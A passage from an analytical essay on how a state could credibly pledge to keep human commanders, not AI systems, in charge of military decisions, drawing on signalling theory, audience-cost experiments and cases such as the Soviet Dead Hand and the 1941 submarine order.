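Even if A found an expense that met Spence's condition, B's leaders would have to draw the right conclusion from it, and the experimental evidence on this is mixed.

*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three controlled experiments on sunk costs. Quek randomly assigned high resolve to some senders, who were more likely than the others to sink costs, as the theory predicts. But the receivers did not yield as the senders expected. They were equally likely to yield whether or not the sender had paid, even though Quek had designed the games so that payment should show which senders had high resolve. A threat that cost nothing deterred 51 percent of the receivers who got one in an online version and 56 percent in a laboratory version at MIT.

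In his later survey on the four kinds of cost, each respondent judged only one kind. The average ratings of the threat, from 0 (very unlikely to be carried out) to 6 (very likely), were:

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

The evidence that installment costs raise credibility is weak. A cost of 10 did better than a cost of 2, but the difference was only marginally significant, and the difference between a cost of 10 and a cost of 0 was not statistically significant.

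I would be cautious about comparing the rows.

At a cost of 0, the four threats are economically identical, but their average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the question evidently mattered a good deal. This gap of 1.34 is larger than the effect of raising the cost from 0 to 10 for sunk costs (0.85), tied hands (0.46) or installment costs (0.35). Only reducible costs had a larger effect (1.84).

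Politicians may respond more to spending than the receivers in the 2016 games did. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* reports a survey experiment with members of the Israeli Knesset, in which both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved a state appeared to politicians and the public. The politicians differed widely in how credible they found the signals, depending on their foreign policy dispositions rather than their military or political experience. The same spending might therefore convince one cabinet in B but not the next.

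A large sunk cost can be real evidence of resolve when a state makes a threat. With this pledge, however, an opportunist can outspend a restrained state, so B's leaders would be easy to deceive if they trusted whoever spent the most.

Those experiments all dealt with threats, and people may be more sceptical of gestures of restraint. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, respondents saw mobilizing a small part of an army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see removing even a large part as conciliatory. If defence ministries react the same way, A could pay for thousands of human planners and get little credit, while one modest purchase of command software would count heavily against it.

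## Tying hands: penalties that fall only if the pledge is broken

Spending money in advance does not show restraint, because an opportunist gains more than an honest state from being believed. A penalty for breaking the pledge avoids that problem, since an honest state never expects to incur it. During the Peloponnesian War, Greek cities that made peace sometimes exchanged hostages, whom the other side would kill if the agreement failed. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on credible commitments (Reiter, 2025), treats this as an early case of tying hands. A city could expect its hostages to live if it meant to keep the peace, but planning an attack put them in danger.

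### Fearon's model of threats

Fearon worked out the modern theory for a state that threatens war. A challenger is considering seizing a province but does not know how much the defender values it. The defender's leader can publicly threaten to fight, knowing that voters will punish him if he backs down.

In a simplified version, the province is worth 10 to a resolute defender and 2 to a half-hearted one, and fighting saves it but brings losses of 6. If the challenger attacks, a resolute defender gets 4 by fighting and 0 by giving way, so it fights. A half-hearted defender would get −4 by fighting, so it gives way.

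If backing down now carries a penalty of 3, a half-hearted defender still gives way, because losing 3 is better than losing 4 by fighting. If the penalty is 5, even a half-hearted defender fights. A resolute defender never backs down, so it never incurs the penalty and can set it at 5 as easily as at 3. A challenger that sees a penalty of only 3 will therefore suspect that the defender is half-hearted, and attack. A half-hearted defender does better to set the penalty at 5 and fight if challenged, or to set no penalty. This reasoning underlies Fearon's first result, that leaders in equilibrium never bluff, meaning that they do not create such penalties and then fail to respond to a challenge.

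His other main result is that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands raises the risk of war. In the example, deterring an attack is worth 2 to a half-hearted defender. A resolute defender would have to spend at least 2 to show that it is resolute, and the half-hearted one would lose its province. With tied hands, both can stake 5, the challenger stays away and neither incurs the penalty. But the challenger may want the province more than expected and attack anyway. A half-hearted defender that has staked 5 then fights a war it would otherwise have avoided by giving way.

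Leaders do sometimes bluff, and Fearon calls it a puzzle that the reasoning against bluffing does not always work outside the model. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offers one explanation. Mobilizing an army costs money whatever happens next, but it also improves the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down. Mobilization therefore both sinks costs and ties hands, and Slantchev finds that bluffing can occur in equilibrium in a model that includes both effects.

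### The same penalty attached to restraint

For the pledge of human judgment, the penalty has to fall on secret deference to AI. Suppose every breach comes to light, an assumption that a later section drops. An opportunist gets 10 − L if it defers, where L is the penalty, and 0 if it keeps human command, so a penalty of at least 10 removes its reason to cheat. Patell and Guest derive the same condition for their case, where the penalty must at least equal what an aggressive state would gain by exploiting its advantage. At exactly 10 the opportunist is indifferent, so B would want a slightly larger penalty.

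The table assumes that B sees an even chance that A is an opportunist. B gets −4 if it turns to AI command.

| Penalty L | Opportunist's payoff from deferring | What the opportunist does | B's expected payoff from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Defers | −6 |
| 6 | 4 | Defers | −6 |
| 12 | −2 | Keeps human command | 0 |

A penalty of 6 hurts the cheater but does not protect B, which still loses 12 when A cheats. A penalty of 12 makes it safe for B to hold back. It also removes the advantage that let an opportunist outspend an honest state, because being believed now raises the opportunist's payoff by 4, from −4 to 0, the same gain a restrained state gets.

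Patell and Guest say that the penalty must exceed the gain that even a highly aggressive government would expect. That would reassure B completely, but B needs less, because it will accept a one-in-three chance of being cheated. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A gains nothing from secret deference, a 20 percent chance that it gains 5, a 15 percent chance that it gains 10 and a 15 percent chance that it gains 20. Without a penalty, the chance of a breach is 50 percent and B turns to AI command. A penalty of 6 would deter A if it stood to gain 5, which cuts the chance of a breach to 30 percent, so B does not turn to AI command. Deterring A even if it stood to gain 20 would take a penalty more than three times as large.

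Fearon's argument against bluffing also applies here. An honest A expects never to incur the penalty, so it should accept one of 12 as readily as one of 6. B should therefore be suspicious if A bargains for a smaller one. But an honest state may also bargain because it fears that investigators will wrongly find it in breach, or because it wants to keep AI command available for a war that goes badly, and an opportunist can cite the same reasons.

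A deposit that A forfeits if it cheats must meet the same threshold. Patell and Guest find it attractive because it does not depend on voters or foreign governments being willing to punish anyone. In their model, however, the state also loses the deposit if its rival attacks. If the same rule applied here, an honest A that deposited 12 and still failed to convince B would end up with −16 instead of −4.

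### Why the opportunist signs too

With a penalty of 12, both types make the pledge and keep it. Patell and Guest prove that the types cannot separate in their basic model. If only restrained states signed, B would trust every signatory, so an opportunist could sign, keep the pledge and get 0 instead of −4. Raising the penalty to 100 would not change this, because an opportunist that keeps the pledge never incurs the penalty.

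B therefore learns nothing about A's motives from A's signature. B still puts the chance that A is an opportunist at 50 percent, but now puts the chance that A will cheat at zero.

If A behaved well for ten years under a binding penalty, B would learn almost nothing about how A would behave without it, since an opportunist would have behaved just as well. If the treaty or law behind the penalty lapsed, B would again face an even chance that A is a cheat, so B has to keep checking that the penalty is still in force.

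Patell and Guest do find an exception. The types can separate if an aggressive state dislikes being held to its promise so much that it would rather face its rival's hostile reaction. Suppose the penalty is 15, and an opportunist that signs and keeps human command loses 8, perhaps because it expects a third country to overtake it. Its choices are:

- refuse to sign, so that B turns to AI command, and get −4;
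- sign and secretly defer, and get 10 − 15, or −5;
- sign and keep human command, and get −8.

The opportunist refuses to sign, while a restrained A signs and gets 0. This happens only if the penalty is at least 14, which is the opportunist's gain plus the loss from B's reaction, and the opportunist would lose at least 4 by keeping its word.

In Patell and Guest's setting, an aggressive state that refused would be choosing a preventive war, and few governments would do that willingly. Refusal is more plausible when B would respond only by adopting AI command. If an opportunist trusted its software enough to expect a payoff of 2 from an open contest, it would refuse any pledge with a penalty above 8.

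B does worse when opportunists refuse to sign, even though it learns A's type. It then turns to AI command half the time and averages −2. If both types sign under a sufficient penalty, B always holds back and gets 0.

### Schelling's advice in reverse

Schelling's best-known examples of tied hands take decisions away from people. In 1956 he considered the Eisenhower administration's threat to answer even minor Communist aggression with nuclear war. Carrying out that threat would have brought nuclear retaliation on the United States, so the Soviet Union might expect the president to back down. Schelling concluded, in a passage that Reiter quotes, that a state seeking maximum credibility should leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion".

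The purest form of this advice is a machine that retaliates automatically. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, sets out the arguments about such a device, which Schelling called a "little black box". An enemy that knows the response is automatic has less reason to test the other side's resolve, and nobody has to find the will to carry out a suicidal threat. But once the device is on, the wrong combination of signals could start a war between the two countries, and an attacker might feed it false signals.

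The pledge binds a state to keep its leaders' discretion, which is harder to arrange than giving it up. An army can burn a bridge behind it so that it cannot retreat, and a government can give a machine control of its missiles, but neither can build a device that makes an officer think. The most a government can do by such means is take the software away from its officers. If officers are to keep using the software as an adviser, the pledge's credibility has to depend more on a penalty for breaking it.

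The pledge also differs from a threat in content, because it specifies only who will decide, not what the state will do if the enemy attacks. Human commanders could decide to invade B tomorrow without breaking the pledge, so B cannot treat aggression as proof of a breach.

### Reiter's objection

States may not want to tie their hands. Reiter (2025), in *Untied Hands*, argues that they avoid doing so to stay free to keep out of a war they do not want, which he calls the "wrong war". He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains wording flexible enough for a member to stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty. American leaders mostly did not believe that their alliances obliged them to fight, though President Johnson thought in 1964 that an alliance bound him to defend South Vietnam. Reiter argues that states that want to strengthen a threat are more likely to sink costs,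 because that leaves them free to change their minds.

If the same were true of restraint, the pledge would be hard to make credible, because it can rely on tied hands but not on sunk costs.

Reiter limits his argument to commitments to go to war. Elsewhere, such as in writing constitutions or sentencing guidelines, he expects people to weigh credibility against flexibility and sometimes choose credibility. Although the pledge does not oblige A to fight anyone, it takes away an option that A's leaders might badly want in a war they were losing. They may therefore treat it much as governments treat alliances, by signing a text with room to escape. The undefined word "major" in the Trump–Xi understanding on military operations leaves that kind of room. Allowing for flexible wording, Reiter finds no clear violation of an alliance treaty since 1945. A vague pledge could have an equally clean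 record because almost nothing would violate it.

An explicit exit clause would be better for B than a hidden loophole. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed either superpower to withdraw on six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002. If A had to give notice before adopting AI command, A's leaders would keep some of their freedom, and B could respond in time and lose 4 instead of 12. In wartime, though, A's leaders would want to switch to AI command within days, and such short notice might be useless to B.

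### The Soviet Dead Hand

In *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (2025), a later chapter of his book, Reiter argues that no state has given a computer the means to go to war independently of human decision-making. He says this is true even of the obvious counterexample, Perimeter, also called the Dead Hand, a Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterattack if an American strike killed the country's leaders.

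Several accounts support him. A 2012 West Hawaii Today article on Valery Yarynich, the colonel who perfected the system, calls it "partially automatic" and says that it went on combat duty in 1985. *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, a book extract published by Engadget, says that Perimeter would look for signs of an attack and then test its links to the General Staff. If the links worked, it would do nothing. If the General Staff was silent, Perimeter would bypass the normal chain of command and leave the decision to a junior officer in a bunker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also describes a man in a bunker with a launch button.

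In the interviews by Hines and colleagues, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, gave a different account. He told Hines in 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the system, which would send up rockets to transmit launch codes to the surviving missiles. Nobody would need to push a button. He said the system was normally off and the Soviet Union would activate it only in a crisis.

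Korobushin's account survives only in notes of a conversation that lasted about an hour, and more than one later source mentions the bunker officer. But Korobushin had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, and if he was right, Reiter's claim is too strong. Even by Korobushin's account, people would have had to turn Perimeter on beforehand, and it was built to respond to an attack, although a sensor error could have started a war.

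Perimeter was also useless for making a threat credible, because Moscow kept it secret. Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who interviewed people familiar with it, said in a KPBS (2009) interview that the United States told the Soviets it kept aircraft in the air around the clock, because it wanted to deter them, but the Soviets did not tell the Americans about Perimeter. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), he adds that the Soviets built it partly "to deter themselves". Presumably, leaders who were sure that their country could retaliate after their deaths would feel less pressure to launch on a doubtful alarm. Automation lower in the chain of command may therefore have given those leaders more time to judge.

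The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* describes American emergency launch systems that still needed an active human decision. In 2023, Johnson saw a consensus among nuclear powers that the danger of accidental nuclear war outweighed any benefit of automating retaliation.

Leaders thus have a strong reason of their own to keep the nuclear launch decision. If they would lose more than they would gain by giving it up, G is below zero and the promise needs no penalty. B can believe this part of the pledge most easily but gains least from it, because A would have kept humans in charge anyway.

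### When speed or better judgment reverses the motive

G is what a state gains from machine command minus what it loses by giving up its own discretion. If speed is worth 2 and discretion is worth 8, G is −6. In a fast campaign, speed might be worth 14 and discretion only 4, so G is 10, as in the running example. Once a war has started, leaders can no longer use their discretion to stay out of it, so Reiter's motive is weaker for campaign plans and targeting than for the decision to fight.

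Discretion is also of little use if the decision comes too late. Korobushin said that Soviet satellites could detect a missile attack about 30 minutes before impact, but that the military did not consider it confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. That left the leaders more than 10 minutes to decide, because their order needed only 13 seconds to reach the launch sites. A crew defending a ship against a swarm of drones may have only seconds to decide.

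Leaders might also come to think that a machine judges better than they do. In Reiter's account, leaders keep control because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. That same fear could lead a leader to follow an AI system's advice if he believed it was better than his generals at telling a false alarm from a real attack. Reiter says states will not let computers start wars even if AI makes the computers more capable. But his historical evidence comes mostly from the Cold War, when no computer could rival a general's judgment, so applying it to advanced AI is an extrapolation.

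His argument also does not cover routine approval. It concerns a state that gives a computer the ability to start a war, and most leaders would notice if they did that. An officer who approves every recommendation can still refuse the next one, so he and his superiors may not feel that they have given anything up. Johnson suggests that people may defer to machines because they assume that the output rests on hard science or that the system works beyond human capacity, or because they fear that it will outsmart them. A government could refuse on principle to automate its nuclear forces while its targeting staff let software settle thousands of decisions.

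### If the gain grows

A penalty that works today may be too small in five years. Suppose better AI raises the opportunist's gain from 10 to 25 while the penalty L stays at 12. Cheating now yields a net 13, so an opportunist will defer, and B's expected payoff from holding back is again −6. L has to rise to at least 25 to make the pledge credible again.

Patell and Guest call a more extreme version of this the power shift problem. A penalty has to restrain a state after AI has made it much stronger, and by then the penalty may no longer deter it. If AI brings enormous economic growth, a sum that seems large now could become trivial, and a state that dominates the others may care little what they think of it. In military command, L can fall while G rises even without such extremes. A deposit that A values at 12 today might be worth only 6 to a richer A.

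Progress in military AI can make threats easier to believe while making the pledge harder to believe. Sterbenz and Trager (2019) point out in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* that, in Fearon's models, a highly resolved state has to stake less as its expected losses from war fall. A strong state that can attack a weak one with autonomous weapons, at little risk to its own soldiers, therefore needs to do less to show that it means its threats. A state making the pledge has to stake more as AI improves, because it can gain more by breaking its word.

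B also has to plan ahead. If B expects G to overtake L in five years and needs two years to build its own AI command system, it must start building within three years. The pledge would then stop restraining B two years before the penalty stopped restraining A.

The two states could set L at 30 from the start, and an honest A would lose nothing as long as nobody wrongly found it in breach. They could instead raise L as military AI improved, but they would have to agree on how much A stood to gain from breaking the pledge. B could learn something from public tests of AI systems, but A's leaders would have good reason to understate the gain they expected.

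### A change of leader

A new government may be more tempted to break the pledge than the one that made it. In an appendix, Patell and Guest argue that this possibility, which they call type shift, can destroy the pooling equilibrium in which both types of government keep their word. Under their rule, the rival acts early if the probability of such a change exceeds a limit.

This equilibrium exists only if the penalty is at least as large as an aggressive state's gain from cheating, so even an aggressive government keeps the promise. The rule wrongly treats every such government as one that will exploit its advantage. If the penalty L is 12 and A turns from restrained to opportunist after signing, A gets −2 by cheating and 0 by keeping its word, so the change makes no difference to B.

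Patell and Guest also start by assuming that a rival who has seen the signal is certain the state is restrained. The rival would be certain only if restrained and unrestrained states sent different signals, so when both types send the same one, it has no such certainty to lose.

B should worry only about a government whose gain from breaking the pledge exceeds L. Suppose B sees a 40 percent chance that a more aggressive government will take power in A, but thinks that only one such government in four would gain more than 12. The chance of a breach is then 10 percent, and B can hold back. If B used the 40 percent figure instead, it would turn to AI command needlessly.

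Their argument does hold in the exceptional case where the types separate. In the earlier example, with a penalty of 15, the opportunist refused to sign because refusing gave it −4, while signing and then cheating gave it −5. A state that becomes an opportunist after signing can no longer get the −4, because B is already holding back. It gets −5 by cheating and −8 by keeping human command, so it cheats. Stopping it would take a penalty of 18, although 15 is enough to deter an opportunist from signing.

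A new leader may also face a smaller penalty. If most of L is the embarrassment of breaking one's own word, a successor who campaigned against the pledge might bear only 5 of the original 12, and a gain of 10 would be enough reason to cheat. A forfeited deposit would cost the state the same amount under either leader.

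## Audience costs: who would punish a broken pledge

If A has put down no deposit, the penalty for breaking its pledge is whatever other people do to its leaders when they find out. Voters might turn them out of office, or their party or army might withdraw its support. This domestic penalty is called an audience cost. Other governments might also stop believing A, which is an international reputation cost.

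In his model, Fearon assumes that voters punish a leader who backs down from a threat. If they do so because they dislike inconsistency, they should also punish a leader who promises restraint and then breaks that promise.

For audience costs to hold A to its pledge, four things must be true. People who matter must learn that A's commanders have deferred to AI, they must disapprove, and they must be able to punish A's leaders. B must also expect all of this in advance, or it will turn to AI command anyway. Because the probabilities of these steps multiply, the expected penalty can be much smaller than the full one. Suppose an opportunist gains 10 by cheating, and losing office would be as bad for A's leaders as a loss of 40. If there is an even chance that voters find out, an even chance that they then mind enough to act, and an even chance that they can act, the expected penalty is only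 5. That is less than the gain from cheating, so the opportunist cheats.

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, which assume that voters find out about a broken promise. The experimenters tell respondents what a leader promised and what the leader then did. But nobody would tell A's voters that staff officers had stopped reading the recommendations they approved.

### Promises to stay out of a war

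Leaders sometimes break public promises of restraint. Abraham Lincoln said in his first inaugural address that there would be no invasion of the South, and less than four months later he authorized an offensive in Virginia. Levy, McKoy and colleagues begin *Backing Out or Backing In?* with his case, then test how Americans react to a president who breaks a similar promise.

The researchers recruited 2,226 people online in the summer of 2014. Each read that a foreign country had invaded its neighbour and that the US president had either threatened to send troops or said that the United States would stay out. The invasion continued, and the president then either used force or did not. Some of those who read that the president had changed course also read that new information, backed by military experts, had prompted the change.

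| What the president said | What the president did | Share who approved |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Threatened force | Stayed out | 29% |
| Threatened force | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |
| Threatened force | Used force | 53% |
| Would stay out | Used force | 41% |
| Would stay out | Used force, citing new information | 51% |

The fairest comparison is between presidents who took the same final action. Among those who used force, breaking a promise to stay out lowered approval by 12 percentage points (53 against 41). Among those who stayed out, making an empty threat lowered it by 22. The experiment therefore found a penalty for breaking a promise of restraint, but it was only about half as large as the penalty for an empty threat, which is the focus of most of the theory.

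Punishment for inconsistency may not account for all 12 points. The two presidents who used force also differed in their opening policy, and some respondents may have preferred the one who threatened the invader from the start. *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2012) makes a similar criticism of earlier experiments on empty threats.

Most of the penalty also disappeared when the president cited new information. The gap shrank to 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Levy and colleagues suggest that respondents may assume a president who goes to war after promising not to has learned something new, even if nobody says so. They also suspect that people hear "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now".

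Both problems would affect the pledge of human judgment. A government caught deferring to AI could say intelligence showed the enemy doing the same, and its generals would probably agree. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) reports that Presidents Trump and Obama could both soften the reaction to an empty threat by saying backing down was "in America's interest", and even Democrats accepted this from Trump. To leave less room for excuses, the pledge could state which events would release A from it. If the only such event were proof that B had turned to AI command, a government that cited any other reason would be admitting a breach.

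It is uncertain whether people punish a leader who breaks a pledge of restraint. Quek found in 2017 that they punished a leader who violated a commitment to peace. But in July and August 2021, Takei and Paolino repeated an experiment by Levy and colleagues and found a penalty only for empty threats (*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, 2022). Respondents were no less supportive of a leader who went to war after promising to stay out than of one who had been consistent. Takei and Paolino suggest that the penalty may depend on the period or the context, or that scholars have overstated how much people care about consistency.

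I read these results as weak support for the pledge. Many studies have found a penalty for empty threats, but only two found one for broken restraint, and a direct replication of one of those two did not. B would be unwise to stake its security on that penalty.

### Would voters mind an AI that was winning?

In all these experiments the broken promise led to a war, and respondents did not learn how the war went. Voters might see a breach of the pledge to keep human judgment quite differently, because deferring to AI could shorten a war or bring more of their own soldiers home.

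Chaudoin's experiment on trade suggests that the public's reaction to a broken pledge may depend on whether people already have a view on the policy. In May and June 2012, he told Americans about a policymaker's decision on trade barriers and gave them arguments for and against the barriers. For some respondents, the argument against was that the barriers broke an international agreement. Hearing this lowered approval of the decision across the whole sample, but nearly all of the effect came from people with no opinion on trade. Those who already had a view, for or against, reacted little.

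He also gives the example of Kenya, which joined the International Criminal Court in 2005. The court later pursued six politicians over violence around the 2007 election. In a January 2012 poll, 82 percent of respondents in the western region of Nyanza were happy about this, compared with 44 percent in the Central region. Kenya had made the same commitment on behalf of both regions, but people's support for honouring it seems to have depended on whether the court was pursuing their own politicians.

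Few voters today probably have a settled view on how a general staff should use planning software, so in peacetime they may object to a broken pledge simply because it was broken. In wartime they would care strongly about winning, so they would probably punish a breach less, just as the temptation to defer to the software grew.

An Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in late 2020 found that about six in ten people across 28 countries opposed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. But Michael Horowitz found in two survey experiments, published in 2016, that such opposition depends on the circumstances. Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when this would protect US forces, and more willing to develop them when other countries were doing so. A government accused of breaking the pledge would surely use both arguments. These surveys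 also predate the AI systems that armed forces now use, and they were about weapons, which may alarm people more than software that recommends a campaign plan for an officer to approve.

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in 2017 that a majority of Americans in their survey would approve of a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 Iranian civilians if the alternative was an invasion expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers. If the prospect of saving soldiers' lives can overcome an aversion to nuclear weapons, I doubt that many people would turn against a government for letting software choose its targets.

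Voters would probably react more strongly if the AI-run campaign went badly, and an opposition party could then blame the government for both the failure and the broken promise. Suppose A's leaders would lose 30 if the campaign failed and nothing if it succeeded, and they think there is a 20 percent chance of failure. Their expected penalty is 6, less than the 10 that an opportunist gains. Such a penalty also protects B poorly, since it falls on A when deference fails, and B has most to fear when deference succeeds.

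### The submarine order of December 1941

In 1941 the United States abandoned a promise of restraint, and its public could have noticed. A 1930 treaty barred its submarines from sinking a merchant ship before getting the people on board to safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. The country had gone to war with Germany in 1917 largely because of such sinkings. In September 1941 President Roosevelt denounced a German submarine's attack on an American destroyer as piracy.

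On 7 December, hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the chief of naval operations, Admiral Harold Stark, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. By the end of the war, American submarines had sunk more than 1,100 Japanese merchant ships.

The order was secret, but the navy's communiqués announced that its submarines were sinking cargo ships. Anyone who knew the treaty could have asked what had happened to the crews. There was no public outcry, and the submarine campaign was not an issue when voters re-elected Roosevelt in 1944. Japan had struck first, the ships carried supplies for its war, and the dead sailors were foreign.

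The United States also faced little punishment abroad. Japan was already fighting it, and Britain had relaxed its own rules in 1940. After the war, Admiral Chester Nimitz told the Nuremberg tribunal in written answers that Japan's surprise attack had justified the order. Partly because of Nimitz's evidence, the tribunal did not base German admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the rules of submarine warfare.

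Breaking the pledge of human judgment might hurt a leader more politically than breaking the submarine rules hurt Roosevelt. Few Americans in 1941 knew those rules, and Roosevelt had not built his reputation on them, whereas a president who had announced the pledge on television would have to answer for his own words. He would also lack Roosevelt's excuse if B had not turned to AI command. But A's government, once at war, could accuse B of doing so in secret, which would be as hard for B to disprove as for A to prove.

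### Trust abroad

Other governments may care more than voters do whether A keeps promises made to them. In a May 2024 survey experiment, 1,515 American adults were asked to imagine that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Some also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All then said how likely they would be to believe that country's commitments in future.

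For China, learning of the broken commitment lowered average belief by 0.40 on a four-point scale, and the share who thought they would believe China fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the average fell by only 0.16, and the 5-point fall in the share was not statistically significant.

In the experiment by Cebul and colleagues, respondents read that China had either kept a territorial deal with Vietnam or later pressed Vietnam for more concessions. Keeping the deal raised belief in China's assurances by about 0.34 on a five-point scale. The design isolates the broken promise fairly well, since everyone who read about China read about the same buildup. But the China that broke its word had also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have reacted to the aggression.

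The gain from a good record was still larger than the loss from military superiority, which was about 0.18. This is encouraging for a strong state that keeps the pledge where others can see it. But the respondents were told how China had treated Vietnam, whereas B would have to judge A's record inside operations centres that B cannot enter.

The 2024 experiment also measured respondents' support for the change of policy, their willingness to work with the country's government, and their trust in that government and in the country's citizens. These four measures, taken for each of two countries, gave eight comparisons, of which only three showed a statistically significant loss. Respondents remained willing to cooperate with a government whose promises they doubted. A state that broke the pledge might therefore lose credibility on military matters and still conclude a trade agreement soon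 afterward.

The earlier calculation based on Sartori's theory assumed that B would never believe A again after an exposed breach, so A would lose all of its future credibility, worth 36. Suppose exposure instead lowered the chance that B believes A by 18 percentage points. A would then lose 0.18 × 36, or about 6.5. With the 5-point fall for Japan, it would lose less than 2. In either case, an opportunist that gains 10 by cheating would cheat even if it were certain to be found out.

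These figures are only a rough guide to what a foreign ministry would do, because they are based on the opinions of American citizens. The experiment may also understate the damage, since it described a vague commitment and a dispute between two other countries. A government that had itself relied on a precise promise would probably be angrier.

The weaker result for Japan matters because allies are often best placed to punish. They share bases, intelligence and sometimes headquarters with A, so they have more cooperation to withdraw than a rival does. But an ally may welcome whatever makes A stronger. Researchers found a similar leniency in Afghanistan, which they called a "home team discount". Harm by the Taliban reduced support for the Taliban much less than harm by the international force reduced support for that force. If A's allies judged its secret use of AI as leniently, most of the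 reputational penalty would have to come from B and its friends, who may not have trusted A much to begin with.

Foreign governments can punish a broken pledge severely when the breach hurts them directly. In May 1916, after a German submarine torpedoed the French ferry *Sussex*, Germany promised the United States that it would stop sinking merchant ships without warning. It resumed unrestricted submarine warfare in February 1917. The United States broke off relations within days and declared war in April.

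Yet the prospect of war with the United States did not stop Germany. Its naval staff expected to starve Britain into surrender before American troops could make a difference. Cebul and colleagues also cite Scott Wolford, who argues that German leaders had come to see American intervention as largely inevitable. A penalty deters a state only if the state can avoid it by keeping its word. If A's leaders become convinced that B will turn to AI command whatever they do, fear of that response will no longer keep them from breaking the pledge.

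### Leaders who face no election

Disapproval does a leader little harm if nobody can act on it. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* finds that audience costs depend partly on whether a country has a free press and on its rules for appointing and removing the executive. People can learn of a broken pledge through a free press, and the rules affect whether they can punish the leader for it. A pledge by China looks weaker on both counts than one by the United States.

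Leaders who do not face elections may still answer to a party committee or a group of senior officers. Members of these groups are much more likely than voters to know how the command staff works, so they are better placed to notice a broken pledge. But they are also more likely to have approved the practice that breaks it. A general who has spent two years building an AI planning system, for example, is unlikely to try to remove a leader for using it.

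### What the rival expects

A real penalty reassures B only if B knows about it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested whether people in a threatened country expect the other side's leader to be punished for an empty threat. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 American adults to imagine that a foreign leader was in dispute with the United States over a military base. In one version the leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and in the other he made no threat.

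The share of respondents who thought the leader's own people would approve of his conduct was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The drop was similar for a dictatorship (30.0 points) and a democracy (27.1 points), and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

This supports the theory of threats but doesn't test the pledge. The scenario included no promise of restraint, and respondents could all see that the attack never came. Respondents were also ordinary citizens asked directly about public approval. An intelligence analyst in B might never think to ask that question, or might assume that a dictator could ignore the answer.

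B could also overestimate the penalty. If B's analysts learned about audience costs from empty threats, they might assume that A's voters would be just as angry about secret deference to AI. Suppose B thinks the penalty is 12, but A's leaders expect only 6. B holds back, an opportunist A cheats and gains a net 4, and B loses 12. Trusting the pledge too little would harm B less. If the penalty really is 12 but B thinks it is 6, B may turn to AI command without need, and each side loses 4.

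Historians and political scientists who have looked at real crises doubt that rivals pay much attention to audience costs. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reviewed crises since 1945, among them Suez, the Sino-Indian War and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any sign of the mechanism. They make four objections:

- Leaders prefer to keep their options open, so they rarely make threats that clearly commit them.
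- The public cares more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matches what the leader said.
- People care about national honour whether or not the leader has made an explicit threat.
- Authoritarian governments do not understand democratic politics in the way the theory requires.

Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in 2012 from crises between great powers. The Cuban missile crisis is an awkward case for the theory, because President Kennedy announced the blockade on television, and such a public commitment should have impressed Soviet leaders. Trachtenberg found that Khrushchev did not take American domestic politics seriously into account. Slantchev disputed Trachtenberg's conclusions, partly because some of Trachtenberg's criticism concerns the difference between democracies and other governments, and Slantchev thinks the theory implies nothing about that difference.

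The objection about ambiguity applies to the pledge with little change. Snyder and Borghard list ways leaders have backed out of their threats, such as arguing that the opponent's act was not the kind they had meant. The Trump–Xi understanding allows the same defence because it leaves "major" undefined. If an opportunist can foresee that this defence will work, the penalty will not deter them.

Defenders of audience costs reply to the historians that selection skews the evidence. When a leader would clearly be punished heavily for backing down, the opponent tends to give way before a crisis begins, so the most effective threats never reach the historical record. Leaders who would be punished heavily for bluffing also avoid bluffing. Historians are therefore left to study the crises in which audience costs were weakest, and Takei and colleagues suggest that this may explain why case studies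 find so little evidence of them.

By the same reasoning, no leader would break a pledge that worked, so nobody would ever see a leader punished for breaking it. This only explains why evidence might be missing, and B cannot safely treat missing evidence as proof that leaders would be punished.

*Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems* (2016) offers another reason why tests may disappoint. Audience costs may help when two sides fight because each is unsure what the other wants, but in theory they should not matter when a state fears that its rival will later have a reason to break its word. The pledge raises both problems. A large enough penalty would still solve the second, but it would have to be large when leaders are tempted to break the pledge. This works against B, because leaders who can choose when to break a promise will do it when they expect the least punishment,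 as the United States did within hours of Pearl Harbor.

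## Laws, contracts and technical locks: making deference harder or dearer

A state can also bind itself without relying on anyone's anger. It can require human command by law, buy software whose maker forbids certain uses, put technical locks on its machines, or leave property with a third country that will confiscate it if the state breaks its pledge.

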